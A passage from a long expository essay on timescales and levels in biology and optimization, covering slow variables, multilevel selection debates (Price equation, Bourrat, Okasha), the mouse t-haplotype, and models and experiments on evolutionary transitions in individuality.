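A variable can also be slow in one sense and fast in another. In the model, the slow variables are those for which the loss rises steeply if they move from their best values. Suppose two weights have curvatures (second derivatives of the loss) of 1 and 0.01, and γ is 0.1. After a displacement, the steep weight recovers 10 per cent of the remaining distance at each step and the shallow one only 0.1 per cent. If equal random nudges hit both at every step, however, the shallow weight wanders about ten times as far. Vanchurin and colleagues would class the steep weight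 as slow because it hardly moves once trained, even though it settles faster than the shallow one.

Ranking the same weights by how long they take to change appreciably therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how long they take to settle, though both times are called "timescales". Tikhonov's theorem depends on settling, so when we apply it, a variable doesn't count as slow merely because it stays constant.

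### Slow variables as predictors

Flack, Erwin and colleagues, in *Timescales, Symmetry, and Uncertainty Reduction in the Origins of Hierarchy*, suggest why slow levels might arise. A slow variable sums up many fast events, so it predicts the near future better than any single event does. Organisms that can detect it face less uncertainty and can adapt their behaviour more finely.

One example is a group of pigtailed macaques. The outcome of any one fight depends partly on passing factors such as fatigue or the presence of allies. A monkey that has lost to another often enough starts to bare its teeth silently at the winner, which signals that it accepts the lower rank. It stops signalling only after winning several fights against that monkey, and the two swap roles only after it wins many more. The distribution of power in the group depends on the whole pattern of signals and changes more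 slowly still. Monkeys seem able to estimate their own place in it, and the most powerful ones break up other monkeys' fights with negligible harm to themselves.

Estimating strength from more fights reduces noise but adds delay. If one monkey wins 70 per cent of its fights with another, a single fight points to the wrong favourite 30 per cent of the time. The standard error of the win rate is about 10 percentage points over 20 independent fights and about 5 over 100. But if the monkeys' strength is changing steadily, the win rate over the last 100 fights reflects their relative strength about 50 fights ago. Flack and colleagues call this danger lock-in, and propose that evolution produces several timescales to balance noise against delay.

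Flack and colleagues' evidence for this is suggestive. When they temporarily disabled the policing of fights, social interaction became riskier and the group more cliquish. This shows that policing matters, but to isolate the effect of slowness, we would want to compare groups whose power structures change at different speeds. They also leave the formal theory for later work.

The monkeys' behaviour partly determines how quickly the slow variable changes. Monkeys that have settled their ranks fight less, so they build up evidence for a reversal more slowly. As with Ashby's homeostat, we can't find the slow variable's rate of change by studying that variable alone.

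Flack and colleagues' other example is a coral reef. Larvae settle within hours or days, while the reef's physical structure lasts for years or decades and affects the waves and currents around it. If every organism on the reef disappeared, many of its effects would continue until it eroded. Here the slow variable is part of the environment, which Vanchurin and colleagues put at the fast end of their three scales, so their order of environment, phenotype and genotype is not a general rule. Like the depth of water in Weinberger's bathtub, the reef sets conditions for faster processes without being an outer loop.

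### Are there levels at all?

Potochnik and McGill would replace levels with scale, a continuous measure of extent in space or time. They allow for "quasi-levels", ranges of scale where particular causes dominate. For example, whether a bird species lives in an area depends mainly on chance at a scale of metres, on other species at a slightly larger scale, on habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and on climate across a continent. We discover the boundaries between these ranges by studying causes, and we might find different boundaries if we asked a different question about the same birds.

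Potochnik notes that the approach also works for time. In the wasp experiment, learning dominates within a day and selection over ten generations, so the quasi-level boundary would lie between the two. That boundary might be irrelevant for a question about the wasps' digestion.

In her more recent chapter, she goes further and doubts that the world, or much of it, has levels. She argues that DiFrisco's criterion produces nests rather than levels. We can compare rates only within one interacting system, so we can't assign processes from different systems to common levels. This is a serious objection to a general theory of levels, but it barely weakens the timescale proposal for nested optimizers. We can separate a fly's learning from the selection that produced it without knowing whether that learning is on the same level as a language model's adaptation to a prompt.

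She also thinks that outside influences shape local behaviour far more often than talk of levels suggests. No redefinition can answer this objection, because it amounts to a claim that well-separated systems are rare. We would have to measure each system's rates and the links between its parts to check.

Eronen takes a deflationary view, which reduces levels to better-defined notions such as scale and part-whole relations. Citing DiFrisco, he argues that time scales are continuous, so there may be no clear answer to where one level ends and another begins. He recommends treating levels in psychopathology as useful idealizations that don't mark deep features of the world.

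But processes can be unevenly distributed along a continuous scale, as in the building with two rooms, where no rates lie between 0.04 and 2.02. *Integration and Causality in Enactive Approaches to Psychiatry* describes a related reply to Eronen by the philosopher Woodward, who thinks that talk of levels is useful "when nature is kind", meaning that what happens at one scale is largely independent of what happens at others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the deflationary view is also compatible with clusters of regularity at certain scales, and that how often biology has them is an open question. DiFrisco and Eronen therefore seem to disagree mostly about whether a gap should be called a level, and perhaps about how common gaps are.

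### Causes over short and long periods

People who divide nested optimizers by speed often add that the slow level shapes the fast one. This sounds like downward causation, the idea that higher-level things genuinely influence lower-level ones. In *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, Umerez (2016) reports widespread opposition to that idea, even among people who aren't strict reductionists. Levels based on rates avoid part of the dispute because the slow process need not consist of the fast ones, as when rainfall influences a wheat crop.

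Weinberger raises a different problem by showing that a variable can be exogenous at one timescale but not at another. Exogenous variables are causes that a causal model takes as given from outside. Over a few years, rainfall affects how much wheat a field yields, but the wheat has almost no effect on rainfall. Over a century, farming can affect the climate, so rainfall is no longer purely an outside cause.

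The bathtub shows that even the direction of a causal arrow can change. Suppose water enters at rate Q and leaves at rate KD, where K stands for the size of the drain and D is the depth. Then

D′ = Q − KD.

Suppose the tub is in balance, with 10 litres a minute flowing in and out, and K then doubles. At first the depth has hardly changed, so the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute. The depth then falls to half its old value, and the outflow returns to 10. Depth therefore helps determine the outflow in the short run, but in the long run the inflow alone determines it, and the depth adjusts until inflow and outflow are equal.

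Weinberger moves between such descriptions using two operations from earlier work by Iwasaki and Simon. Equilibration, used to zoom out, treats a variable as having already settled. Exogenization, used to zoom in, ignores very weak influences and treats very slow variables as constants. Both involve some idealization, but Weinberger argues that we need them because causal models depend on assumptions about which variables are independent.

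The same applies to genes and learning. During one wasp's day, the gene pool is an outside cause, because her genes affect how well she learns but her day has almost no effect on the pool. Over ten generations, the wasps' success in the tube determines which gene variants spread. So "the slow level shapes the fast one" describes the day well but leaves out the fast level's effect on the slow one over ten generations. The filter equation explains both cases, since one wasp's wrong turn barely changes the gene pool, but a lasting difference in success between carriers of different variants does change it.

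The statement holds over any period for a deployed language model with fixed weights, but during training it holds only between weight updates.

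## Does each level of selection need its own timescale?

Groups usually reproduce more slowly than their members, and species more slowly than organisms, so it is natural to think of each level of selection as a process with its own speed. The usual definition doesn't require this. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
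- These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
- Fitness is heritable, so parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same.

Lewontin held that the logic of natural selection applies at every level of biological organization. His conditions for selection concern differences between units of one kind, not how fast one level changes compared with another.

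A difference in speed might still make two processes of selection distinct. But the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat has argued that biologists mistake one process for two because they measure it over different periods.

### Altruists in two groups

Suppose two groups of ten contain 8 and 2 altruists. Each individual has 1 offspring plus twice the fraction of altruists in its group, minus 0.5 if it is an altruist. Offspring are the same type as their parents and stay in the group, and the parents die. In the first group, altruists average 2.1 offspring and the others 2.6. In the second, altruists average 0.9 and the others 1.4. Altruists have fewer offspring than the others in both groups, but across the population they average 1.86 offspring against 1.64 for everyone else, because most altruists live among other altruists.

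The multilevel Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, separates these effects. Let P_k be the fraction of altruists in group k, W_k the average number of offspring per member, and w̄ the average for the whole population. In slightly different notation from that of Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, the change in altruists' overall share is

ΔP̄ = Cov(W_k, P_k)/w̄ + E(W_k ΔP_k)/w̄.

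The first term is the effect of selection between groups. It contains a covariance, which is positive when groups with more altruists have more offspring per member. The second term is the average effect of selection within groups. Both terms give larger groups more weight.

In the first generation, the groups average 2.2 and 1.3 offspring per member, and the population averages 1.75. The between-group term is 0.135/1.75, a gain of 0.077. Altruists' share falls from 0.80 to 0.76 in one group and from 0.20 to 0.14 in the other, so the within-group term is −0.08/1.75, a loss of 0.046. Altruists' overall share therefore rises by 0.031. Both changes happen in the same generation, so the two levels of selection act on the same timescale.

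If the groups never mix, the outcome changes over time:

| Generation | Altruists in first group | Altruists in second group | First group's share of population | Altruists overall | Fraction of variance between groups (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
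| 4 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The last column explains the reversal. An individual has 1 + 2P − 0.5a offspring, where P is the fraction of altruists in its group and a is 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else. The covariance of offspring number with a is 2V_b − 0.5V_t, where V_b is the variance in altruism between groups and V_t is the total variance. Altruism therefore spreads only while r, the ratio V_b/V_t, is above 0.25. By generation 3, the first group makes up 85 per cent of the population, so selection has much less difference between groups to act on.

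A biologist who compared the start with generation 5 would conclude that selection had favoured altruism, while one who compared it with generation 6 would conclude the opposite, even though both had counted correctly and the rules of reproduction never changed.

The two terms of the Price equation don't always correspond to two levels of selection. Bourrat repeats an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which an individual's fitness depends only on its own height, but the members of each group happen to be equally tall. The equation assigns all of the selection to the between-group term, although belonging to a group makes no difference to anyone's fitness.

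### Counting members and counting groups

The altruist example measures a group's fitness by its members' offspring, but we could instead count the daughter groups it founds. *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a 2006 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, treats these as two fundamentally different kinds of multilevel selection, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Biologists call them multilevel selection 1, where a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, and multilevel selection 2, where groups have a fitness of their own.

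The two measures can rank groups differently. If one group grows from 10 members to 30 without splitting, while another grows from 10 to 20 and then splits in two, the first has produced more members but the second has produced more groups.

Okasha argues that the two kinds of selection are distinct causal processes, not two descriptions of one process. He accepts that whatever happens to groups must depend on what happens to their members, since groups consist of their members, but he denies that it depends on the members' *fitness*. A group's success might depend on other properties of its members, just as, in his view, the fitness of an organism such as a human doesn't depend on how many cells it has.

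### One process measured over two periods

Bourrat (2014) argues in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* that comparing fitness between levels requires the same care as comparing it between species. An average mouse has more offspring in a generation than an average elephant, but no biologist would conclude that mice are fitter, because the two animals live in different environments and an elephant generation is much longer. Bourrat says we should therefore compare two types of individual, and then the corresponding types of group, in the same environment over the same period. We can be certain that selection acts separately at each level only if the two comparisons give opposite results. If they agree, there could be one process or two.

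Bourrat's main example is sexual reproduction. Asexual organisms have an advantage over sexual ones because they don't put half their reproductive effort into producing males, but asexual species tend to go extinct sooner. Okasha and others had concluded that selection among organisms favours asexual reproduction while selection among species favours sex. Bourrat objects that they measured the organisms' fitness over about a generation and the species' fitness over up to millions of years. Environments change more over long periods, so if asexual reproduction is better in stable conditions and sex in changing ones, a single process of selection would produce both patterns.

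In *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Bourrat applies the argument to cells and the organisms they form. In a hypothetical example, the cells of organism A have 2 descendants per cell generation and those of organism B have 1.43, but A has 3 offspring and B has 4. A therefore appears fitter than B as a collection of cells but less fit as an organism. Both take the same time to reproduce, but B goes through more cell generations to mature. When cell fitness is measured over one organism generation, it is 3 for A and 4 for B, the same as their numbers of offspring.

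This is a good objection to the usual evidence from sex, because the length of the measurement period could explain the conflict. It is weaker as an argument that only one process exists. Bourrat acknowledges that we can't measure the fitness of species over short periods or of organisms over very long ones, so nobody can run the controlled comparison. He prefers the single process partly because it is simpler and partly because extinctions and the formation of new species ultimately consist of the births and deaths of organisms.

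The altruists partly fit his argument. Someone who measured individuals over six generations and groups over one would find that altruists do worse than other individuals but the mostly altruistic group does better than the other group, and might infer two opposed processes. Over one generation, however, altruists also do better than other individuals, so the two comparisons agree.

Selection among individuals and selection among groups can favour opposite types over the same six generations. The 10 original altruists have about 343 altruist descendants, fewer than the 377 descendants of the others. But the group that began with 8 altruists has grown to 699 members, while the other has grown to only 21. Bourrat could reply that altruists now make up only 49 per cent of the larger group, so it no longer counts as mostly altruistic and its growth isn't a success for groups of that type.

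Bourrat gives another reply in his 2024 paper, where he defines fitness as a long-run growth rate. He argues that if groups can't grow beyond a certain size, they can't leave many descendants in the long run unless their members do too. This answers Okasha's point about cells, because a lineage of organisms can't multiply indefinitely without its cells multiplying as well. The argument doesn't apply to the altruists, whose groups grow without limit. Bourrat accepts that the fitness of groups and of members can differ in such cases, and he mentions species as a possible example. This concession weakens his earlier argument about sex, in which the groups were species.

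The biologist Matthew Herron tested the cell argument by looking for a counterexample. In his blog post *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*, he imagined a four-celled colony in which every cell founds a new four-celled colony, giving four daughter colonies and 16 cells. A mutation that stops half the cells from reproducing leaves two daughter colonies and 8 cells, so it halves fitness at both levels. A mutation that halves the number of cells in a colony does the same. The two levels agreed in every case he tried, but he remained unconvinced that they always do, since a single counterexample would refute the claim.

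### A weaker kind of independence

In the 2024 paper, Bourrat asks whether selection at two levels could be independent in any useful sense. He still rejects strong independence, in which selection on groups would vary regardless of what happened to their members. He requires only that we could, in principle, change the strength of selection on members without changing the strength of selection on groups, in a way consistent with groups consisting of their members.

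The Price equation fails this test because its between-group and within-group terms don't measure two influences that we could adjust separately. Suppose one group of two has trait values of 1 and 2, another has 2 and 3, and each individual has as many offspring as its trait value. The strength of selection is the slope of relative offspring number against the trait, which is 0.5 both within each group and between them. If we lower one trait value in the second group from 2 to 1 without changing the offspring numbers, the slope within that group falls to 0.25, but the slope between groups rises to 1 because the group's average trait value also falls.

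Bourrat proposes a different division. He splits an individual's trait into α, its value when the individual is alone, and γ, whatever group life adds. Selection on α is selection on individuals, and selection on γ is selection on groups. In his example, lowering one individual's α reduces the strength of selection on individuals from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves that on groups at 1. The woodlouse, which resists drying out better in a group than alone, may be a real case. Changing one woodlouse's own resistance might not affect the benefit of huddling, though Bourrat says an experiment would be needed to show this.

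If an altruist is just as altruistic alone as in company, γ is zero for every individual in our two groups, so the proposal implies that there is no selection on groups. This result is awkward because altruism is the standard example of group selection. Dividing offspring numbers in the same way, instead of traits, doesn't help, because Bourrat finds that this version fails his test.

Weak independence doesn't require the levels to run at different speeds. Bourrat's calculations assume that individuals and groups reproduce at the same time in each generation. So although Bourrat attributes many apparent levels to mismatched periods, weak independence can still distinguish levels when the timescale ratio is 1.

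### How often groups compete

Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, adds timing to a model of competition within and between groups. He begins with a hypothetical fossil record in which horses get larger. Larger horses might have outcompeted smaller ones within each species, or smaller horses might have won within each species while the species with the largest horses survived longest. In the second scenario, selection among species determines the trend, even though it is rare and selection among individuals is frequent.

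Frank writes an individual's fitness as

w = (x/y)(1 − y)^s,

where x is how fiercely the individual competes for resources, y is the average in its group, and s is how often groups compete relative to individuals. Competing harder than one's neighbours raises x/y, but a group of fierce competitors wastes resources and does badly against other groups. The level of competitiveness at which selection balances is

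z* = (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs),

where r can again be the fraction of variance that lies between groups.

If r is 0.5 and groups compete as often as individuals, z* is 0.5. If groups compete a hundredth as often, z* rises to 0.99, and selection within groups almost completely determines the outcome. Frank, following the biologist George Williams, says that local competition often dominates because it is so much more frequent. But a high r can compensate for this. If r is 0.99, z* is about 0.50 even when groups compete a hundredth as often, because individuals in the same group differ too little for competition between them to matter much.

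In this model, s is close in meaning to the timescale ratio ε. When s is 1, selection acts both within and between groups, and reducing s weakens selection between groups. The model therefore has two levels even without a gap in speed, though a gap changes how much each level contributes to the outcome. If anything, a wide gap makes the slower level easier to ignore.

### Levels without a speed requirement

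In *What are the 'Levels' in Levels of Selection?*, Eronen and Ramsey define levels without referring to speed. On their account, units form a level when they interact in ways that affect one another's fitness, and a higher level exists when those units are parts of larger units that also interact in such ways. They consider the philosopher William Wimsatt's list of 18 typical features of levels, one of which is that processes are slower at higher levels, but find the list too vague to identify levels of selection.

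They also reject control as a criterion. Endocrine glands control hormone levels throughout the body, but that is no good reason to call glands a level of selection. The same reasoning applies to Flack and colleagues' coral reef, which doesn't compete with other reefs for descendants.

Eronen and Ramsey's definition identifies places where selection could act at two levels. It doesn't settle the dispute between Okasha and Bourrat, who disagree about whether selection on the larger units is a separate process. But it does allow two levels to run at the same speed, and one of their examples of selection on genes shows that this happens. The example is meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of an animal's sperm or eggs.

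### A gene that cheats in sperm production

The best-known case is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a variant of a large part of chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a single block. A male with one t copy and one normal copy makes equal numbers of t sperm and normal sperm but, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a poison and antidote system then impairs only the normal sperm's tails. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes the normal sperm as moving vigorously but making little progress. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* reports that, as a result, 90 to 100 per cent of the male's offspring inherit the t copy, instead of the usual half. Females pass it on at the normal rate.

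The t-haplotype harms the mice that carry it. Most variants kill embryos that inherit two copies. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, carriers that mated with other carriers had litters about 40 per cent smaller than those that mated with non-carriers, with four pups instead of seven. The inheritance pattern predicts a similar reduction. If the father passes on t 90 per cent of the time and the mother half the time, 45 per cent of their embryos will have two copies.

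A simple model shows how selection acts on both the sperm and the mice. Suppose a large population mates at random, males with one copy of t pass it on in 90 per cent of their successful sperm, and every embryo with two copies dies. If 20 per cent of adults carry one copy, t makes up 10 per cent of their copies of the chromosome. It is then in 10 per cent of eggs and 18 per cent of successful sperm, so its frequency among new embryos is 14 per cent. The 1.8 per cent of embryos with two copies then die, which lowers the frequency to 12.4 per cent. Selection among sperm added 4 percentage points, and the deaths of embryos removed 1.6.

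The frequency keeps rising until two thirds of adults are carriers. From then on, cheating adds 13.3 percentage points in every generation and embryo deaths remove the same amount, so the frequency stays constant even though selection at both levels is stronger than before.

The t haplotype in mice is a problem for the view that conflicts between levels come from measuring over different periods. When 20 per cent of mice are carriers, t chromosomes leave more copies of themselves than normal ones do, but carriers lose 9 per cent of their embryos and non-carriers lose none. These opposite effects on chromosomes and mice occur in the same population and generation, which is what Bourrat's test requires for two levels.

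Bourrat could reply that the case falls outside the assumptions of his 2024 paper, because a mouse doesn't consist only of copies of chromosome 17. He could also insist on using long-run growth rates, since the share of carriers rises along with t and both eventually level off. Either way, he would not be attributing the conflict to different periods.

The t-haplotype also comes close to what Herron was looking for. It spreads even though it lowers the reproductive success of the mice that carry it, whereas in his examples the success of cells and colonies always changed together. Every cell in each of his colonies had the mutation, so cells with and without it never competed inside a colony. A male mouse with one t copy, however, produces two competing kinds of sperm. The case still doesn't meet Herron's strictest standard, which requires a gene to become more common at one level while becoming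 rarer at the other.

At most about 30 per cent of wild mice carry t, much less than the model predicts. Hartl (1970), in *Analysis of a general population genetic model of meiotic drive*, explains that mice tend to breed in small, inbred family groups, so a model of one large population is only a rough guide. For this reason, Lewontin and Dunn had simulated small populations in 1960. Chance matters more in a small family and can eliminate t.

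Sperm competition changes the frequency of t only when mice breed, and embryo deaths change it just as often. The two processes therefore have the same timescale, even though sperm compete for a much shorter time than a mouse lives. Their opposition may be very old, since biologists think the t-haplotype has existed for 1.5 to 2 million years. Someone who looked for levels of selection only where there were gaps in timescale would miss this opposition.

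## How do timescales change when parts become a new individual?

The t-haplotype competes inside a mouse, which is already an individual, but the mouse's distant ancestors were single cells that lived and reproduced on their own. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) noted that in several major steps in the history of life, units that could once reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells formed animals and plants, and insects formed colonies. Biologists call these steps major transitions in individuality. *Individuality Through Ecology* distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which the parts are close relatives, like an animal's cells, from egalitarian ones, in which they are only distantly related.

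Okasha points out that transitions change the question about levels of selection. The usual, synchronic question is where selection acts, given the existing levels. The diachronic question is how those levels arose. An answer can't assume groups that already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, because it has to explain how groups gained those abilities. The difference in speed between levels also needs explaining. A free-living cell has one generation time, but an animal's cells divide many times in each animal generation.

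### Why a slow upper level can lose

Parts that compete with one another can destroy the whole, as cancer cells do. In *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales*, Luo and Mattingly (2015) show how this danger depends on the relative rates of individual and group reproduction. In their model, cooperators reproduce at rate 1 and cheats at rate 1 + s, and each newborn replaces a random member of its own group. A group in which a fraction x of members cooperate produces an identical copy of itself at rate w(1 + gx), and the copy replaces a random group. Here g is the advantage of cooperative groups, and w is the model's timescale ratio, the rate of group events divided by the rate of individual ones.

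With very many large groups, the outcome depends on λ = wg/s and on how many groups are almost purely cooperative at the start. With time in units of 1/s, the ratio of cooperators to cheats in every group shrinks as e^(−t), so a group that is still half cooperators at a late time t must have started with a cheat fraction of only about e^(−t). If the share of groups that start with a cheat fraction below z is proportional to z^θ for small z, the groups still cooperative at time t descend from roughly a fraction e^(−θt) of the original groups. They have also out-reproduced groups of cheats by a factor of roughly e^(λt). Multiplying the two gives e^((λ−θ)t), which grows only if λ is greater than θ.

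Luo and Mattingly prove that cooperators vanish if λ is at or below θ, and otherwise settle at an average share of 1 − θ/λ. If all initial compositions are equally common, θ is 1. The table uses θ = 1 and sets g to ten times s.

| Group rate divided by individual rate (w) | λ | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 1 | none |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 90 per cent |

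The threshold ratio of speeds depends on the size of g relative to s and on how common almost purely cooperative groups are at the start. If g is 200 times s, half the population stays cooperative even when groups reproduce a hundred times more slowly than individuals. If almost purely cooperative groups are rarer at the start, so that θ is 3, even w = 0.2 is too slow in the table's example.

Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, extended the model to cases where the payoff from cheating depends on what the rest of the group does. Cooney and Mori (2021), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, then proved a general threshold:

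λ* = θπ(1) / [G(1) − G(0)].

Here π(1) is a cheat's advantage in a group of nearly all cooperators, and G(1) and G(0) measure how well all-cooperator and all-cheat groups reproduce, respectively. As before, λ combines the relative rate of group events with the relative strength of selection at the two levels.

Fast group reproduction doesn't always solve the problem. In one of Cooney and Mori's examples, G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x², so groups do best with 75 per cent cooperators. But as competition between groups becomes arbitrarily strong, the population concentrates around 50 per cent, where a group does exactly as well as one made up entirely of cooperators. They call this the shadow of lower-level selection. Cooney found that cooperation can't survive at all when an even mix is best for the group, because G(1) then equals G(0) and no finite λ is large enough. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior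 of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) reports simulations of groups competing in pairs, in which the shadow seems to persist.

### Devices against competition among the parts

A group can lower the threshold by changing the terms in the formula. Luo and Mattingly show that if some groups start with only cooperators, cooperation eventually takes over no matter how slowly groups reproduce. Their model has no mutation or migration, so these groups never acquire a cheat, and θ is 0.

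A single-cell bottleneck produces such pure groups in every generation, because all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilized egg. More generally, if N randomly chosen individuals start each group, the fraction of variance between groups is 1/N. The altruists in the earlier example needed this fraction to be above 0.25, so if their groups re-formed this way every generation, altruism would spread with three founders (1/3) but not with five (1/5).

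Mutation still produces cheats as the body grows. If one cell division in a billion creates a cheat, a body that grows to a trillion cells will produce about a thousand of them. But each cell is only about forty divisions from the egg. If cheats gain no advantage along the way, a given cell in the next generation's bottleneck therefore has about a 4 in 100 million chance of carrying a new cheating mutation.

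A separate germ line makes it harder for cheats to gain that advantage. Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in life, so a mutant cell that spreads through the liver leaves no descendants in the next generation. Policing instead reduces π(1), the amount a cheat gains. For example, a queen bee suppresses egg-laying by workers. Some philosophers include such mechanisms in the definition of an individual. *Scaffolding individuality* describes one account on which a collective needs both heritable variation in fitness and a mechanism that polices its parts or separates it from other collectives to count as an individual.

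### When slow groups can win

In a stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation, cooperators do worse than cheats when rare but better when common. Each group therefore moves towards all cooperators or all cheats, depending on its starting share of cooperators. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) finds that any amount of competition between groups lets cooperation take over, as long as some groups start with enough cooperators to move towards full cooperation.

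A wide gap in speed is harmless here because groups have settled into different states by the time they compete, much as the fast variable in εx′ = y + x − x³ could settle at either of two values. In Luo and Mattingly's model, by contrast, every mixed group moves towards all cheats, so slow selection between groups eventually has almost no variation to act on.

Group structure may favour interactions with two stable outcomes. In simulations from *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* (de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen, 2026), up to 120 individuals of a thousand possible types interacted with random payoffs. When the population consisted of several groups that could split, pairs in which the more common type wins became more frequent, and pairs that can coexist became less frequent. The groups necessarily reproduced more slowly than their members, because a group of twenty that splits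 in half needs about ten more births before it can split again, even if it always splits when full.

According to *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations*, a model by van Vliet and Doebeli (2019) shows that microbes can evolve to help their animal hosts even when helping slows their own growth. This can happen if hosts get their microbes mainly from their parents and host generations are short compared with the time microbes take to evolve, which can be much longer than the time they take to divide. If helping reduces a microbe's growth by 1 per cent per generation, the ratio of helpers to non-helpers falls by about 10 per cent over ten microbial generations, 63 per cent over a hundred, and more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand. A host's lifetime could therefore be short enough for help to evolve when it slows microbial growth slightly, but too long when it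 slows growth a lot.

Biologists disagree about how much inheritance from parents matters. Models by Roughgarden suggest that hosts can acquire useful microbes by filtering them from the environment, rather than inheriting them from their parents. *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations* reports that hosts lose less fitness when the environment changes if their microbes go through several generations within each host generation.

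### A life cycle for bacterial mats

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tried to start a transition in the laboratory. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in still broth, where oxygen runs out except near the surface. Mutants that overproduce a glue form a mat at the surface. Other mutants then stay in the mat without making glue, and spread until it collapses.

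The researchers used these cheats to reproduce the mats. One mat-forming genotype founded each generation, and its mat had six days to produce cheats without collapsing. The researchers then moved the cheats to fresh broth, where they had three days to produce new mat-formers, one of which founded the next generation.

In a first run, 120 lines had to repeat this cycle, and lines that failed were not replaced. All were extinct by the sixth generation. In the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight, and whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population took its place. After ten generations, every population still had viable lines. Both runs used the same schedule, so the life cycle was equally slow compared with cell division, but the lines persisted only when successful ones could multiply.

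The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, although each mat contained fewer cells. More of their mats also produced cheats in time for the researchers to collect them on day six, when the proportion of mats with cheats peaked. In the most successful line, a mutation in a DNA-repair gene had made a run of seven identical DNA letters unstable. Gaining or losing a letter there turned glue production off, and restoring the original length turned it back on.

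A control experiment kept the bottleneck and the competition among lines but used mat-formers instead of cheats to found new mats. These lines didn't evolve the same kind of development. So a slow cycle with selection among groups was not enough to produce it, and the kind of life cycle also mattered.

### Did the mats' fitness separate from the cells'?

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of the lines had become decoupled from the fitness of their cells. The biologist Richard Michod had introduced the idea of decoupling to describe how a group becomes an individual as cooperation and conflict control raise the group's fitness at its members' expense. Okasha distinguished three stages. A group's fitness is at first its members' average fitness, then proportional to that average, and finally no longer proportional to it.

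Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) reject this interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. The co-authors include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey from the original experiment. The paper applies Bourrat's argument about unequal measurement periods to the experiment, which measured the lines' fitness over a whole life cycle but counted cells only at the end of the six-day mat phase.

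They also prove, for a large class of models, a precise version of Bourrat's point that groups of limited size can't keep multiplying unless their members do too. Once the proportions of small and large groups are stable, group fitness and member fitness are equal when measured over the same events.

Bourrat and colleagues think the experiment revealed a trade-off between traits. A similar one occurs when researchers select yeast for sinking quickly. Round cells do best alone, but elongated cells pack better into the clusters that sink fast. Selection on clusters therefore produces cells that would do worse on their own, without any transfer of fitness. Bourrat and colleagues propose that a better sign of a transition is a mutation that breaks such a trade-off, so that a lineage does well at both tasks.

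The proof convincingly shows that a lineage can't be fitter as a set of groups and less fit as a set of cells over the same period. But it assumes that all the cells in a group are genetically identical and leaves out cheats, so it doesn't rule out selection inside a group favouring a mutant that destroys the group, which is the danger in Luo and Mattingly's model.

### Cycles imposed from outside

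The bacteria's nine-day cycle came from their surroundings. Biologists call surroundings ecological scaffolding when they make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parents before the groups can do this themselves. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes the basic requirement as separate patches with limited resources and limited movement between them. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, give the example of reeds in a pond. Each reed supports its own mat of cells, and when a mat sinks, cells from another can colonize the empty reed. Selection then acts at two speeds, one set by how often cells divide and the other by how often mats replace each other.

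In *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020) modelled cells that disperse between patches at imposed intervals. The interval matters because fast-growing cells also use up their food quickly. Suppose one cell founds each patch, a patch can feed 1,024 cells, and numbers halve every hour once the food is gone. Fast cells double every hour and slow cells every two hours. If dispersal comes after 10 hours, a fast patch has 1,024 cells to send out and a slow patch has 32. After 20 hours, the fast patch has one cell left and the slow patch has 1,024. Slow cells do better whenever the interval is longer than about 13 hours.

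In this example, a slower upper level favours restraint, the opposite of Luo and Mattingly's result. This is because a single cell founds each patch, so fast and slow cells never share a patch. If fast mutants appeared in a slow patch, a longer interval would give them more time to take over.

In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020), Doulcier and colleagues simulated communities of red and blue cells, with selection favouring communities that had an even mix. A small sample from a successful community founded each new one. Sampling makes inheritance unreliable. With fifteen founders from an evenly mixed parent, the share of red cells typically differs from a half by about 13 percentage points. The cells eventually evolved interactions that brought a community back towards an even mix as it grew. This works only if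 the cells have time to correct the mix before the next sampling, so here the upper level benefits from being slow.

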